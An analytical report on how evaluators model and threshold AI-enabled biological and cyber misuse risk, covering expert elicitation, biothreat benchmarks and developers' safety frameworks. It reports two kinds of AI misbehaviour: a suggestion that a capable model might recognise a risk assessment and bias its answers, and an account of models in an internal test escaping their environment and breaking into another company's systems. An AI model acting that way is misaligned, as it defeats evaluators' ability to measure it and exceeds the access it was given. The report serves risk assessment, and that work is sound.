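Step 1 is to choose scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a method of attack. In cybersecurity, published lists of each gave 560 combinations, far too many to model. The team removed implausible ones, favoured those with a historical record, and added a few that AI might newly make possible. They admit this favours familiar attacks, but think this is acceptable for a forecast of about a year.

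Step 2 breaks each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate: how many actors there are, how often each one tries, how likely each stage is to succeed, and how much damage follows. More detail makes each question easier to answer and lets analysts match a stage to a particular test. But if the stages become too narrow, experts may imagine different versions of the attack, and their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

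In step 3, analysts estimate the baseline without AI from incident reports, case studies and past frequencies, and a specialist reviews their estimates. To test this review, the team gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had secretly falsified along with their written justifications. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, in a field with plentiful records.

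Step 4 identifies key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies for an AI model's ability, usually benchmark scores. A suitable benchmark must be unsaturated, be trusted by other researchers, and test skills that the scenario requires.

In step 5, the experts connect the indicators to the risk. They look at about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they suppose it is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve and estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group using that model would complete a given stage. Their estimates form a curve relating benchmark performance to probability. When a new model comes out, analysts can use its benchmark performance to read the probability off the curve without consulting the experts again. The curve's accuracy depends on how well the experts guessed what else a model can do if it can solve each task.

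Step 6 combines the experts' estimates in a simulation. A computer picks a value for each quantity from the range the experts gave, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The output is a spread of possible results, which an analyst could use to estimate, for instance, the chance that annual damage exceeds a given sum. Anterola and colleagues have not yet run this simulation, even for cyberattacks. They chose the inputs themselves and report single figures rather than ranges, which they describe as illustrative.

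### Where the method stops for biology

For biology, Anterola and colleagues can complete only the early steps. They define scenarios that match the wording of developers' thresholds and show how the probability of success would break down into stages. They do not estimate the number of attempts or the harm per success, so the formula cannot give an expected number of casualties. They conclude that the evidence is too limited to support a quantitative floor, meaning a minimum trigger for stronger safeguards that every developer would share.

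The record of biological attacks is too thin to base risk estimates on, so analysts have to judge how likely a hypothetical person would be to complete a stage of an attack if they tried. Experts can make these judgments carefully, but nobody can check them against past attacks. Cybersecurity analysts, by contrast, can correct their estimates using breach reports and software-flaw databases.

The later steps fail for related reasons. No biological test is unsaturated, accepted across the field and broad enough to cover the whole chain, whereas in cybersecurity a simulated company network comes close to meeting all three conditions. No published set of expert estimates for biology covers every stage separately, starts from an explicit baseline and has support from several developers, though existing studies have some of these features. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation,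 is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act, with SaferAI responsible for risk modelling.

Anterola and colleagues describe how a floor would work if the estimates existed. It would take effect only if AI multiplied attackers' simulated chance of success by more than an amount fixed in advance, and if the improvement came at the stages that currently hold attackers back. They present this as a specification for future work and say the exercise was useful because it identified what evaluators should measure next.

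Murray and colleagues are slightly more hopeful about the historical record. They note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on the risk. For very rare events, however, that limit is loose. A dam with a 9 per cent chance of failing each year would still have about a 6 per cent chance of standing for 30 years, so 30 years without a failure would be weak evidence that a dam was safe. The record of biological attacks is also a weak guide to AI risk because nearly all of it predates capable AI models.

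### Scoring without attack rates

One way around the missing data is to score only what biologists can judge. RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026) does this for AI-assisted changes to viruses, grouped under five viral functions. It scores each change on one axis for how severe the consequences could be and on another for how much technical capability a person would need to make it, including how far AI lowers that requirement for less skilled people.

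The two axes correspond to parts of the expected-harm formula. Severity resembles h, the harm per success. Required capability affects both P, the chance of success, and N, since more people can attempt something that needs less skill. Neither axis covers how many people want to cause harm, so the tool scores how dangerous a possibility is without estimating how often anyone will act on it. This restriction is sensible given how poor the evidence about intentions is.

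Keeping severity and difficulty as separate scores limits the comparisons that the tool can support. If one change is both more severe and easier to make than another, it clearly deserves more attention. If it is more severe but harder, somebody has to decide how much extra severity outweighs a given amount of extra difficulty. Combining the scores into a single number would build in that decision without showing it. Multiplying them would also be misleading unless the scales had been built for it, because a severity of 4 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 2.

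Scores of this kind also go out of date. RAND expects the technical barriers to keep falling as AI tools become easier to obtain. If they do, the same biological change will need a new capability score even though its severity stays the same. RAND proposes using its scoring tool as a basis for regulatory red lines and conditions on federal funding, so a regulator would have to decide how often to rescore and whether a laboratory that had complied under last year's score must stop the work.

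Other schemes assign categories. The Global Risk Index, described in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, placed 13 of 57 biological AI tools in its "Red" group. Categories are easy for officials to use, but they hide differences within each group, and a tool just below the boundary may be almost as worrying as one just above it.

Risks can also be compared without scores. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six kinds of catastrophe on seven qualities in order to match each risk with suitable precautions. The qualities include whether the harm is intentional and whether it comes from an AI that works well or one that fails. The paper puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in a single class and labels their reach "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved.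 That label is hard to accept for a contagious disease. Comparing risks in words avoids false precision, but it can still overlook contagion, on which the case for ranking pandemics first depends.

### Expert judgement and forecasts

Every method for scoring biological risks relies heavily on expert judgment. Murray and colleagues collect opinions with the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). The experts first estimate alone, so that a confident colleague cannot sway them. They then discuss the results as a group and revise their own answers privately. For each quantity, every expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess, and states how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. Asking for the extremes helps reduce overconfidence.

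The simulation preserves any disagreements that remain among the experts. Each run takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert's answers. If half the panel thinks a stage is nearly impossible and the other half thinks it is easy, the results will form two clusters. Averaging the answers would produce a middling probability that none of the experts believed. However, this method gives every expert equal weight, including any who are badly wrong.

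The procedure takes a lot of expert time. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of knowledge. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts took part in the full procedure for a single scenario. Other uplift estimates came from language models simulating experts, and one human expert checked those for implausible values. The procedure is likely to be even harder to carry out in biology, where Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to understand both the field and AI than in cybersecurity.

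The choice of experts can therefore affect the answer substantially. *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion* (Del Castello and Willis, 2025) demonstrated a repeatable way to assess how technology affects the ability to develop harmful agents, and recommended applying it with a broader variety of experts. Anterola and colleagues want panels to include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity. Someone who studies attackers may know little about how well hospitals and laboratories would respond, and vice versa.

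Professional forecasters are another possible source. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts. Participants thought the best general forecasters might match specialists on some questions, but doubted that this would hold for highly technical ones. Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that have since been settled, such as elections. A good record on such questions shows that someone is careful with probabilities in general, but is much weaker evidence of accuracy about an event that has hardly ever happened.

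Language models are the cheapest source of estimates but also the most awkward, because the analyst is asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are. In tests by Murray and colleagues, language models simulating experts gave fairly consistent answers. Their estimates followed the same trend as those of one of two human groups, but the two groups differed from each other, so agreement with either is limited evidence of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues add that a capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and bias its answers.

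*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, goes further than Anterola and colleagues in putting numbers on biological risk. Its model has six quantities, which run from the number of people with the resources and intent to attack, through their chances of success, to the probability of an epidemic and the resulting deaths. It estimates these from past cases, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. Where an event has no precedent, it uses comparable events in other fields. These give analysts a starting point, but much of the uncertainty then lies in which comparison they choose.

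The case for publishing such numbers is that they expose assumptions. Two people who disagree about whether AI increases a risk "significantly" may have no real dispute or a very large one, but if one estimates a twofold increase and the other a tenfold increase, they can find out which stage of the model they disagree about. Murray and colleagues also argue that numerical predictions can be publicly proven wrong. If a model implies ten times the usual damage and no such increase appears, its builders have to revise it.

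That last advantage mostly disappears in biology. Jackson and colleagues compare AI risk models with flood models, which analysts can check against flood records. Nobody can check a model of unprecedented catastrophes this way. The researchers warn that extra detail may then give a false sense of accuracy, because small changes in poorly supported inputs can produce large changes in the result.

Errors in the inputs may also be correlated. Five quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities form forty-five. Most current risk models treat the quantities as independent, although an AI model that is unexpectedly good at one stage is likely to be good at others. Similarly, if evaluators fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, every estimate that depends on their tests will be too low, and the simulation will produce a narrow range around the wrong answer.

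Analysts can still check a model by varying each input to see which ones change the conclusion, or by building several models with different structures and comparing the results. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on the order of priorities may matter more than agreement on the totals. Two models might produce very different estimates of annual damage but the same ranking of precautions. Analysts can also test parts of a model against experiments. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before controlled studies of AI-assisted hacking and then compare them with the results. Analysts could do the same for biology with harmless laboratory tasks, which would test some of the estimated probabilities of success, but not the estimates of how many attackers there are or how much harm they might cause.

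The evidence needed depends on the decision. A rough estimate may be enough to choose which experiment to fund next, because a mistake does little harm and the experiment may correct it. Declaring a model safe to release requires confidence that the risk is below some limit, and current estimates of biological risk cannot provide that confidence. Anterola and colleagues were right to stop before setting a floor, even if GovAI's numbers are useful for finding where experts disagree.

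### How developers' own frameworks score

Developers also have to weigh severity against probability when deciding which risks to work on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI review from December 2025, graded twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

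The parts of the review closest to scoring and comparing risks gave similar results, with a median of 16 per cent for identifying risks, which includes modelling how they turn into harm, and 17 per cent for analysing and evaluating them. The reviewers calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would still score only 39 per cent on risk analysis, the lowest of the four areas they examined. They suggest this may be partly because the methods are still under development, which is consistent with the difficulty of scoring biological risks.

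Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating its risk tolerance, the greatest combination of probability and severity it would accept. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a stated tolerance, even a perfect estimate of expected harm would not be enough to decide whether to release a model. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which cannot be scored until someone identifies them.

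These grades measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The reviewers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Malcolm Murray, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos worked on both the review and the six-step method, and the criteria follow an earlier framework led by Campos, so a low score partly reflects how far a company's approach differs from the one SaferAI favours. Some of the documents have since changed. Anthropic, the highest scorer, issued a new version of its framework in February 2026.

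## How is a harmful outcome linked to what a model can do?

Evaluators who rank deliberately caused pandemics first still need to decide what to ask a model. They have to work out who might try to cause one, what stops those people now, and whether a model could help them overcome those obstacles. This takes less evidence than calculating expected harm, because it doesn't require estimating the number of attempts, but it relies just as heavily on expert judgement.

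### Ladders and gates

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the problem in terms of gates and ladders. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A ladder is everything that actor can use to reach the gate, such as expertise, money, equipment, staff and access. Most actors already have part of the ladder. AI can add rungs by supplying information, writing code or troubleshooting failures, and the danger depends on how much of the climb is left after that. The height of a gate represents difficulty, not severity, so someone has to rank the harms first.

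On this view an impressive skill is not dangerous in itself. It becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno calls it significantly dangerous if more people could then cause the harm, or could cause it faster, on a larger scale, more reliably or more secretly. An evaluation should therefore answer six questions:

1. What is the harmful outcome, and at what point does it become feasible?
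2. Who is the actor, and what does that actor already have?
3. Which bottleneck does the model remove or weaken?
4. How much does this change the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of the harm, or the expertise it requires?
5. What human help and physical constraints remain?
6. Could the same capability also strengthen the defence?

An ordinary benchmark score gives some evidence on the third question and very little on the others.

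Evaluators also speak of a risk chain, meaning the stages between forming an intention and causing the harm, because the ladder is misleading in one respect. A climber can step over a missing rung, but an actor who lacks something indispensable is stuck, however good the rest of the preparation. Economists say that a constraint binds if loosening it would change the result, and the same idea applies here. If someone wants to sell bread but has no oven, better recipes don't help, because the missing oven is the binding constraint. Once they have an oven, poor technique may bind instead, and then a model that can explain why a loaf collapsed is very useful.

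A capability can start to matter without any change in the model when somebody removes a different obstacle. An evaluator who identified the binding constraint two years ago may therefore now be testing for the wrong thing.

Evaluators do not agree on how to divide the chain. OpenAI's tests, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cover five stages, while other evaluators use six or more. OpenAI puts capabilities it considers too poorly understood to measure in a separate class, and develops the threat model further before writing tests for them.

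### The same capability in different hands

A novice, a trained individual, a team of experts and a state start with very different skills and resources, so the same model may help one of them past an obstacle and make no difference to the others. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a small extremist cell with a state. The cell would probably ask a model basic questions, and the main danger is that it obtains any weapon at all. The state already employs skilled scientists and would ask about advanced techniques, so the danger is more that it produces larger quantities or new agents.

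They think earlier benchmarks focused on sophisticated threats, even though low-skill actors are more likely to attempt an attack, have more to gain from a model and can still do substantial harm. But testing for low-skill actors is difficult because their questions may be identical to an innocent beginner's.

Luca Righetti's bioterrorism report for GovAI starts from one outcome, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. Righetti identifies three technical barriers that make this very unlikely today and describes an AI capability that would erode each one. He then supposes that a future model has two of the three capabilities. In this scenario, the share of people able to do the necessary laboratory work rises from about 20 to 40 per cent among 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, from about 1 to 11 per cent among 20 million people with bachelor's degrees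 in science or engineering, and from 0.1 to 1 per cent among 200 million others.

Which group gains most depends on the measure. People with doctorates gain most in percentage points, but their success rate only doubles, while the rate for those with bachelor's degrees rises elevenfold. The number of people who would succeed rises by about 30,000 among those with doctorates and by about two million among those with bachelor's degrees. These figures are assumptions about a hypothetical model, but if they held, an evaluator who tested only whether AI helps specialists would miss nearly all of the increase.

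Righetti also assumes that members of the two less specialised groups would become twice as likely to try. Ackerman and colleagues similarly warn that access to a model may make an actor more confident of success. A test of the model alone cannot detect this effect.

Other capabilities mainly help experts. CSIS describes how researchers used AI models in August 2026 to design bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. Of the nearly 300 designs they made and tested, 16 worked. The project needed expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so Musheno doubts that it brings a malicious novice much closer to any gate. A well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider might gain more.

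*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, shows how a developer could write this reasoning down. Its sample statement describes a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree. The developer assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such people. A model would therefore be worrying if it gave them doctoral-level advice on technique in a form they could use, and the developer lists the tests of that ability. Readers can then dispute specific assumptions, for instance by arguing that the group would have more money or that a different barrier is the main obstacle.

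### Rating capabilities by actor

In 2024, Sophie Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *The Near-Term Impact of AI on Biological Misuse*. They rated how much AI capabilities might help each of several kinds of actor. Shanghai AI Lab used those ratings to choose what to test in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applied a framework the Lab had written with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

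The framework analyses each risk under three headings: deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. In biology, the Lab uses the first heading, slightly confusingly, for the kind of actor. The second covers three broad scenarios: obtaining known agents, making existing ones more harmful, and developing new ones. The third covers what the model can do. Two capabilities had ratings that ran from moderate to significant uplift:

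| Actor | Skills and resources | Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Troubleshooting laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Less than undergraduate biology, basic facilities at home | Moderate | Significant |
| Highly skilled individuals | Post-doctoral expertise in one area, limited facilities | Considerable | Significant |
| Somewhat capable groups | Tens of researchers, doctoral expertise in narrow areas | Considerable | Significant |
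| Moderately capable groups | Hundreds of researchers, sophisticated facilities | Considerable | Moderate |

Scientific reasoning is rated least helpful where the user cannot do much with it, and troubleshooting is rated least helpful in a large organisation, presumably because a researcher there can ask a colleague. None of the four categories is specifically for states, so the ratings are of little use for assessing the actors with the most resources.

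The ratings are expert hypotheses about uplift. Evaluators can use them to decide what to test, but a high test score does not confirm them because it measures only capability. The ratings also cover only uplift, so "significant" help to a novice who remains far from being able to cause harm may matter less than "moderate" help to a group that is nearly able to.

The Lab left out three other capabilities: autonomous biological research, the combination of language models with biological tools, and general-purpose biological models. It said these could give actors "qualitatively different levels of uplift", but no standardised benchmarks for them existed. As the Lab acknowledged, the available benchmarks therefore partly determined which capabilities it tested, although the threat model was supposed to determine this. The Lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested had reached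 its early-warning zone for biological and chemical risks, and it said that stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling.

### From categories to prompts

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework builds new tests by working down from the threat, rather than relying on existing tests. Ackerman and colleagues, of the consultancies Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, described it in three papers in December 2025. So far it covers only bacteria, as a trial of the method.

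They saw three main faults in earlier benchmarks. First, the benchmarks did not account for differences between actors. Second, the questions dealt almost entirely with biology, although an attacker also faces practical problems that a biologist would not think to ask about. Third, the questions had no structure connecting them to the tasks an attacker must complete. A model that answers only 25 per cent of a benchmark correctly would still be dangerous if those answers amount to fairly complete instructions for one task. Conversely, if 20 questions depend on the same skill, a small improvement in that skill can look like a large increase in risk.

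The framework has five levels. Categories are the broad areas of activity in a biological attack, and each is divided into elements. Tasks are the specific activities within an element. Queries are questions an attacker might need to answer to complete a task, and prompts are the exact words an evaluator gives a model. Because each prompt belongs to a query, task, element and category, an evaluator can trace a worrying answer to the part of the threat it concerns, or add up results at any level.

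Ten biosecurity experts reviewed a draft of the top two levels, which ended up with 9 categories and 27 elements. Their comments also led the team to call the result a "schema" instead of the usual "chain", because a chain suggests a single fixed order and real attackers may go back to earlier steps or take alternative routes.

The same experts then identified 117 tasks, marked each as essential or merely helpful, and judged how much a language model might contribute, from "none" to "extensive". The team asked them to choose tasks that would stay much the same for at least five years, so that the structure would outlast individual technologies.

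Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote the queries. The team included the non-experts, most of them capable graduate students, to imitate attackers who lack training. At least three people worked on every task, and five worked on those where experts expected AI to help most. They wrote 2,991 queries, about 26 per task. The team removed those that were incomprehensible, duplicated others, concerned terrorism in general, or were easy to answer without AI, and set aside some that read more like finished prompts, which left 1,361.

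The largest category has 279 queries and the smallest has 30. A simple average over all queries would therefore give the largest category more than nine times the weight of the smallest, although nobody has shown that it matters that much more. The categories let evaluators avoid this by reporting results for each one separately.

### Which prompts discriminate?

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned this structure into a benchmark. They gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts from red-team exercises, existing benchmarks and people writing prompts online. After removing duplicates, checking quality and screening for what they call uplift diagnosticity, they kept 1,010, or about one in seven.

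A prompt is diagnostic if a good answer would show that the model offers something ordinary search tools do not. The team tested the prompts with non-AI search tools and kept those that people could not easily answer that way. A prompt could qualify if the information was not on the web, the question needed more analysis than a simple search allows, finding everything would take hours, or the search gave a wrong answer.

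This screening is the framework's most useful idea because it accounts for marginal risk when choosing questions. However, the four reasons represent quite different kinds of help. A model may remove a barrier if it supplies information that is hard to find anywhere, but if a determined attacker would have found the information in an afternoon anyway, the model just saves them that time.

The comparison with search engines also becomes less informative over time. Once people can download a capable open model, a new model that gives the same answers adds little to the risk. Prompts on which AI outperforms a search engine may therefore not distinguish a new model from last year's.

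### What the pilot found

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried the 1,010 prompts on one open model, which they did not name for security reasons. They took steps to keep refusals low, and the model refused about 8 per cent of the prompts. They found this worrying because they would expect a safe model to refuse most of them even then.

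Fifteen experts then rated 942 answers. The prompts call for long, open-ended responses, so a computer could not mark them against an answer key. The experts scored accuracy, completeness and hazard from 0 to 10. The paper calls the hazard score "safety", but a higher score means a more dangerous answer. The experts also rated how novel each answer was and how likely a user would be to accept it. The team set two cut-offs, 6 for a cautious evaluator and 8 for a more tolerant one.

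| Measure | Average score | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazard | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three together | – | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The model's answers were usually correct, but few were also complete and hazardous. A test that counted only correct answers would have made the model look far more dangerous than the experts thought it was. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low biosecurity risk.

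They also combined the ratings into a single score, with cut-offs of 55 and 70. Before adjustments, the score has two parts, each with a maximum of 50. One is five times the hazard rating, and the other is half the product of accuracy and completeness. The published formula multiplies the two parts, which could give scores as high as 2,500 before adjustments. But the reported average is 32.81, and the average ratings give about 17.2 and 17.4 for the two parts. Their sum is about 34.5, close to the reported average, so the team probably added them. If so, a perfectly accurate and complete answer with no hazard would score only 50 before adjustments, below both cut-offs, which seems sensible.

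About 10 per cent of answers reached the lower cut-off on this score, and 1.6 per cent reached the higher one. Results did not differ drastically between categories or between the four reasons for including a prompt. But comparisons between categories are rough because the smallest category had only about 18 rated answers, judging by its percentages, so one answer would change its result by more than five percentage points.

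The pilot leaves two of the framework's concerns unresolved. It reports results by category and by reason for inclusion, but not by type of actor, so it does not show whether the model would help a novice more than a specialist. It also does not break results down within categories. One per cent of 942 answers is about nine, and nine dangerous answers scattered across unrelated tasks would be much less worrying than nine that together covered one essential task, which is why the prompts were organised by task. The team could presumably use its data to check how the dangerous answers were distributed across tasks.

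The pilot also had no comparison group, so the team inferred uplift from good answers to prompts that a search engine had failed to answer. A deeper limitation, which Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge, is that to their knowledge nobody involved in the project has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. Attackers may think of routes that the experts missed, so the team recommends combining the benchmark with red teaming. The benchmark also does not yet cover models that act as agents or operate biological tools.

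### Does testing models neglect the rest of the chain?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators have concentrated on what models know and neglected most of what an attacker would have to do. Getting information is an early step, and harm occurs only after someone has made and released a dangerous agent. They found no empirical study connecting information from language models to success at later steps.

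They recommend three changes. Researchers should analyse the whole chain, with help from biologists and risk management specialists. They should also pay more attention to models built or adapted for biology and less to general-purpose models as a class. Policymakers should support more precise threat models and better experiments before they require developers to run assessments of doubtful value.

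The first recommendation follows directly from the idea of a binding constraint. For the second, Peppin and colleagues reasoned that the risk from biological tools lies mainly with states and other sophisticated users because the tools take so much skill to use. This recommendation is harder to accept now because general-purpose models working as agents can increasingly operate such tools for people who lack that skill.

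Much of Peppin and colleagues' evidence also came from GPT-4-generation models. By July 2025, as Shanghai AI Lab noted, OpenAI had rated its ChatGPT Agent "High" for biological and chemical capability, and Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, partly as a precaution. Peppin and colleagues themselves described biological harm from AI as a future risk and warned against dismissing it. Some of them worked at Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop general-purpose models and would benefit if regulators focused on something else, but this does not weaken the argument about the chain.

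Evaluators can reply that nobody can safely test the full chain, because a complete test would mean preparing an attack. Musheno writes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce settings such as advanced laboratories, and that evaluators should not try to make them do so, given recent containment failures. Even a written description of the chain may be hazardous. Ackerman and colleagues restrict their ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint, and removed details of four categories from the public version of the schema.

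This reply is correct but does not fully answer the objection. Peppin and colleagues asked for analysis of the whole chain, and analysts can do much of that on paper while testing only the parts that are safe to test. Righetti's model is an example. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, follows the principle that tasks should correspond to individual steps of a pathway, so that evaluators can combine the results to estimate success on the whole pathway.

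Putting the steps together is the difficult part. Cybersecurity researchers can test this by running a complete attack inside a simulated network. When Shanghai AI Lab did so in 2025, several models that could exploit single weaknesses failed to finish the attack. Some broke into the first machine and then lost track of the larger goal. Adding up their scores on separate steps would have overstated what they could do.

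That gap did not last long. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, completing much of the attack on their own. Evaluators in biology have no equivalent of a simulated network where they could watch such a gap close. They can measure performance on separate steps, but they don't know how much those results overstate success on the whole chain, or when the results will stop overstating it.

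## What level of capability counts as too dangerous?

Nobody can safely test a whole attack, so developers have to decide how capable a model can become at the testable parts before it needs stronger protection. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the leading AI companies committed to stating in advance which risks they would find intolerable without adequate safeguards. Most now do this with capability thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve companies' published policies.

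### Three developers' thresholds

A biological threshold is clear only if it specifies who the model would help, what harm could follow, and what baseline the help must exceed. Anthropic has issued five versions of its framework in 2026, and the table uses the latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. For OpenAI, the table uses the second version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and for Google DeepMind, version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* was still comparing these OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions in July 2026.

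| Threshold | Who gets the help | Harm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | New weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | The best AI models of 2023 |
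| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Highly dangerous new threats, or a model completing the work without people | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

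Anthropic and OpenAI both set a lower threshold for helping people with modest training make a known biological threat, and a higher one for helping capable people make a new one. Google DeepMind defines actors by their resources instead of their education, so its framework might classify a poorly funded biologist or a well-funded beginner differently than the other two would.

Of the five thresholds, only Anthropic's higher one mentions pandemic-scale harm, so it comes closest to the argument for ranking pandemics first. All five group biological weapons with chemical ones, and Google DeepMind's also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer can therefore announce that a model has crossed the threshold without saying which kind of weapon the model could help with.

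The baseline gets the least attention but can decide the result. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of several frameworks and finds that Meta's baseline includes existing AI as well as textbooks and the internet. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) A baseline that includes existing AI rises with every release. If each new model helped people 10 per cent more than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but after seven releases people would get almost twice as much help (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95).

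A baseline fixed at 2021 or 2023 would show the whole increase in risk since then, but a new model can exceed it while adding nothing to what anyone could already download. Developers need the fixed baseline to see how far the risk has grown, and the moving one to see how much a particular release would add.

### Outcomes and capabilities

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much extra harm the developer expects. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity without reaching Google DeepMind's.

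Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, show how capability and outcome thresholds can give different results. They are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply to use Mythos. Both must get the same result under a capability threshold, but they could get different results under an outcome threshold because the expected harm depends on who has access and what the safeguards block.

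Meta based its danger thresholds most directly on outcomes in the framework it published in February 2025. It started with catastrophic outcomes, described scenarios that could lead to them, and then considered how much a model would contribute. If a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario, and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing the model. If the model gave significant help but not enough to carry out the scenario, Meta would hold back its release.

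The word "uniquely" makes the strictest response hard to trigger. Suppose two companies independently build models that could each enable an attacker to carry out the same scenario. Both models would cross a capability threshold, and the world would be more dangerous than before either existed, but neither model would meet the condition because neither is unique.

Outcome thresholds are closer to what people care about, but applying one requires estimating expected harm, and the evidence on biology is too limited for that. In practice, a company with an outcome threshold still has to test capabilities and then make a judgement about harm that outsiders cannot check. Capability thresholds are therefore more usable for now, provided that the developer explains why the capability matters.

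### Who has to prove what?

Test results are often inconclusive, and the decision then depends on the burden of proof. In a rule-out evaluation, the developer must show that the model lacks the dangerous capability, so safeguards apply if the result is unclear. In a rule-in evaluation, safeguards apply only once someone shows that the model has the capability.

A simple calculation shows how far apart these standards can be. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, C the cost of safeguards, and L the average loss from releasing a dangerous model without them. If the safeguards would prevent that loss, they are worth having whenever:

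p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If the loss from leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, a developer should apply them once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 2 per cent. A developer that waited until it was 90 per cent sure would leave many models without the safeguards they needed. Real safeguards prevent only part of the loss and also obstruct legitimate scientists. Both raise the break-even probability, but it stays low for catastrophic harms.

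Both of the best-known decisions of 2025 followed this reasoning. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) records that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help its threshold described. Anthropic therefore released the model with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards without having established that the model needed them. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the model as High.

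Ruling out a capability by comparing a model with a stronger one takes less work. Anthropic reports on its transparency page that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests, and that Opus 5.5 does not reach the company's higher thresholds. Anthropic can then reasonably conclude that Sonnet 5.5 doesn't reach them either. But this conclusion depends entirely on the judgement about Opus 5.5, so a mistake there would carry over to every weaker model Anthropic clears the same way.

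Ruling out a capability gets harder as models improve, because they begin to pass tests that earlier models had reassuringly failed. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. The company has since shifted part of the burden of proof from capabilities to safeguards. Its policy now recommends that once a model crosses a biological threshold, the developer make a strong argument that neither access to the model nor theft of it will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

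### The novel-weapons threshold in 2026

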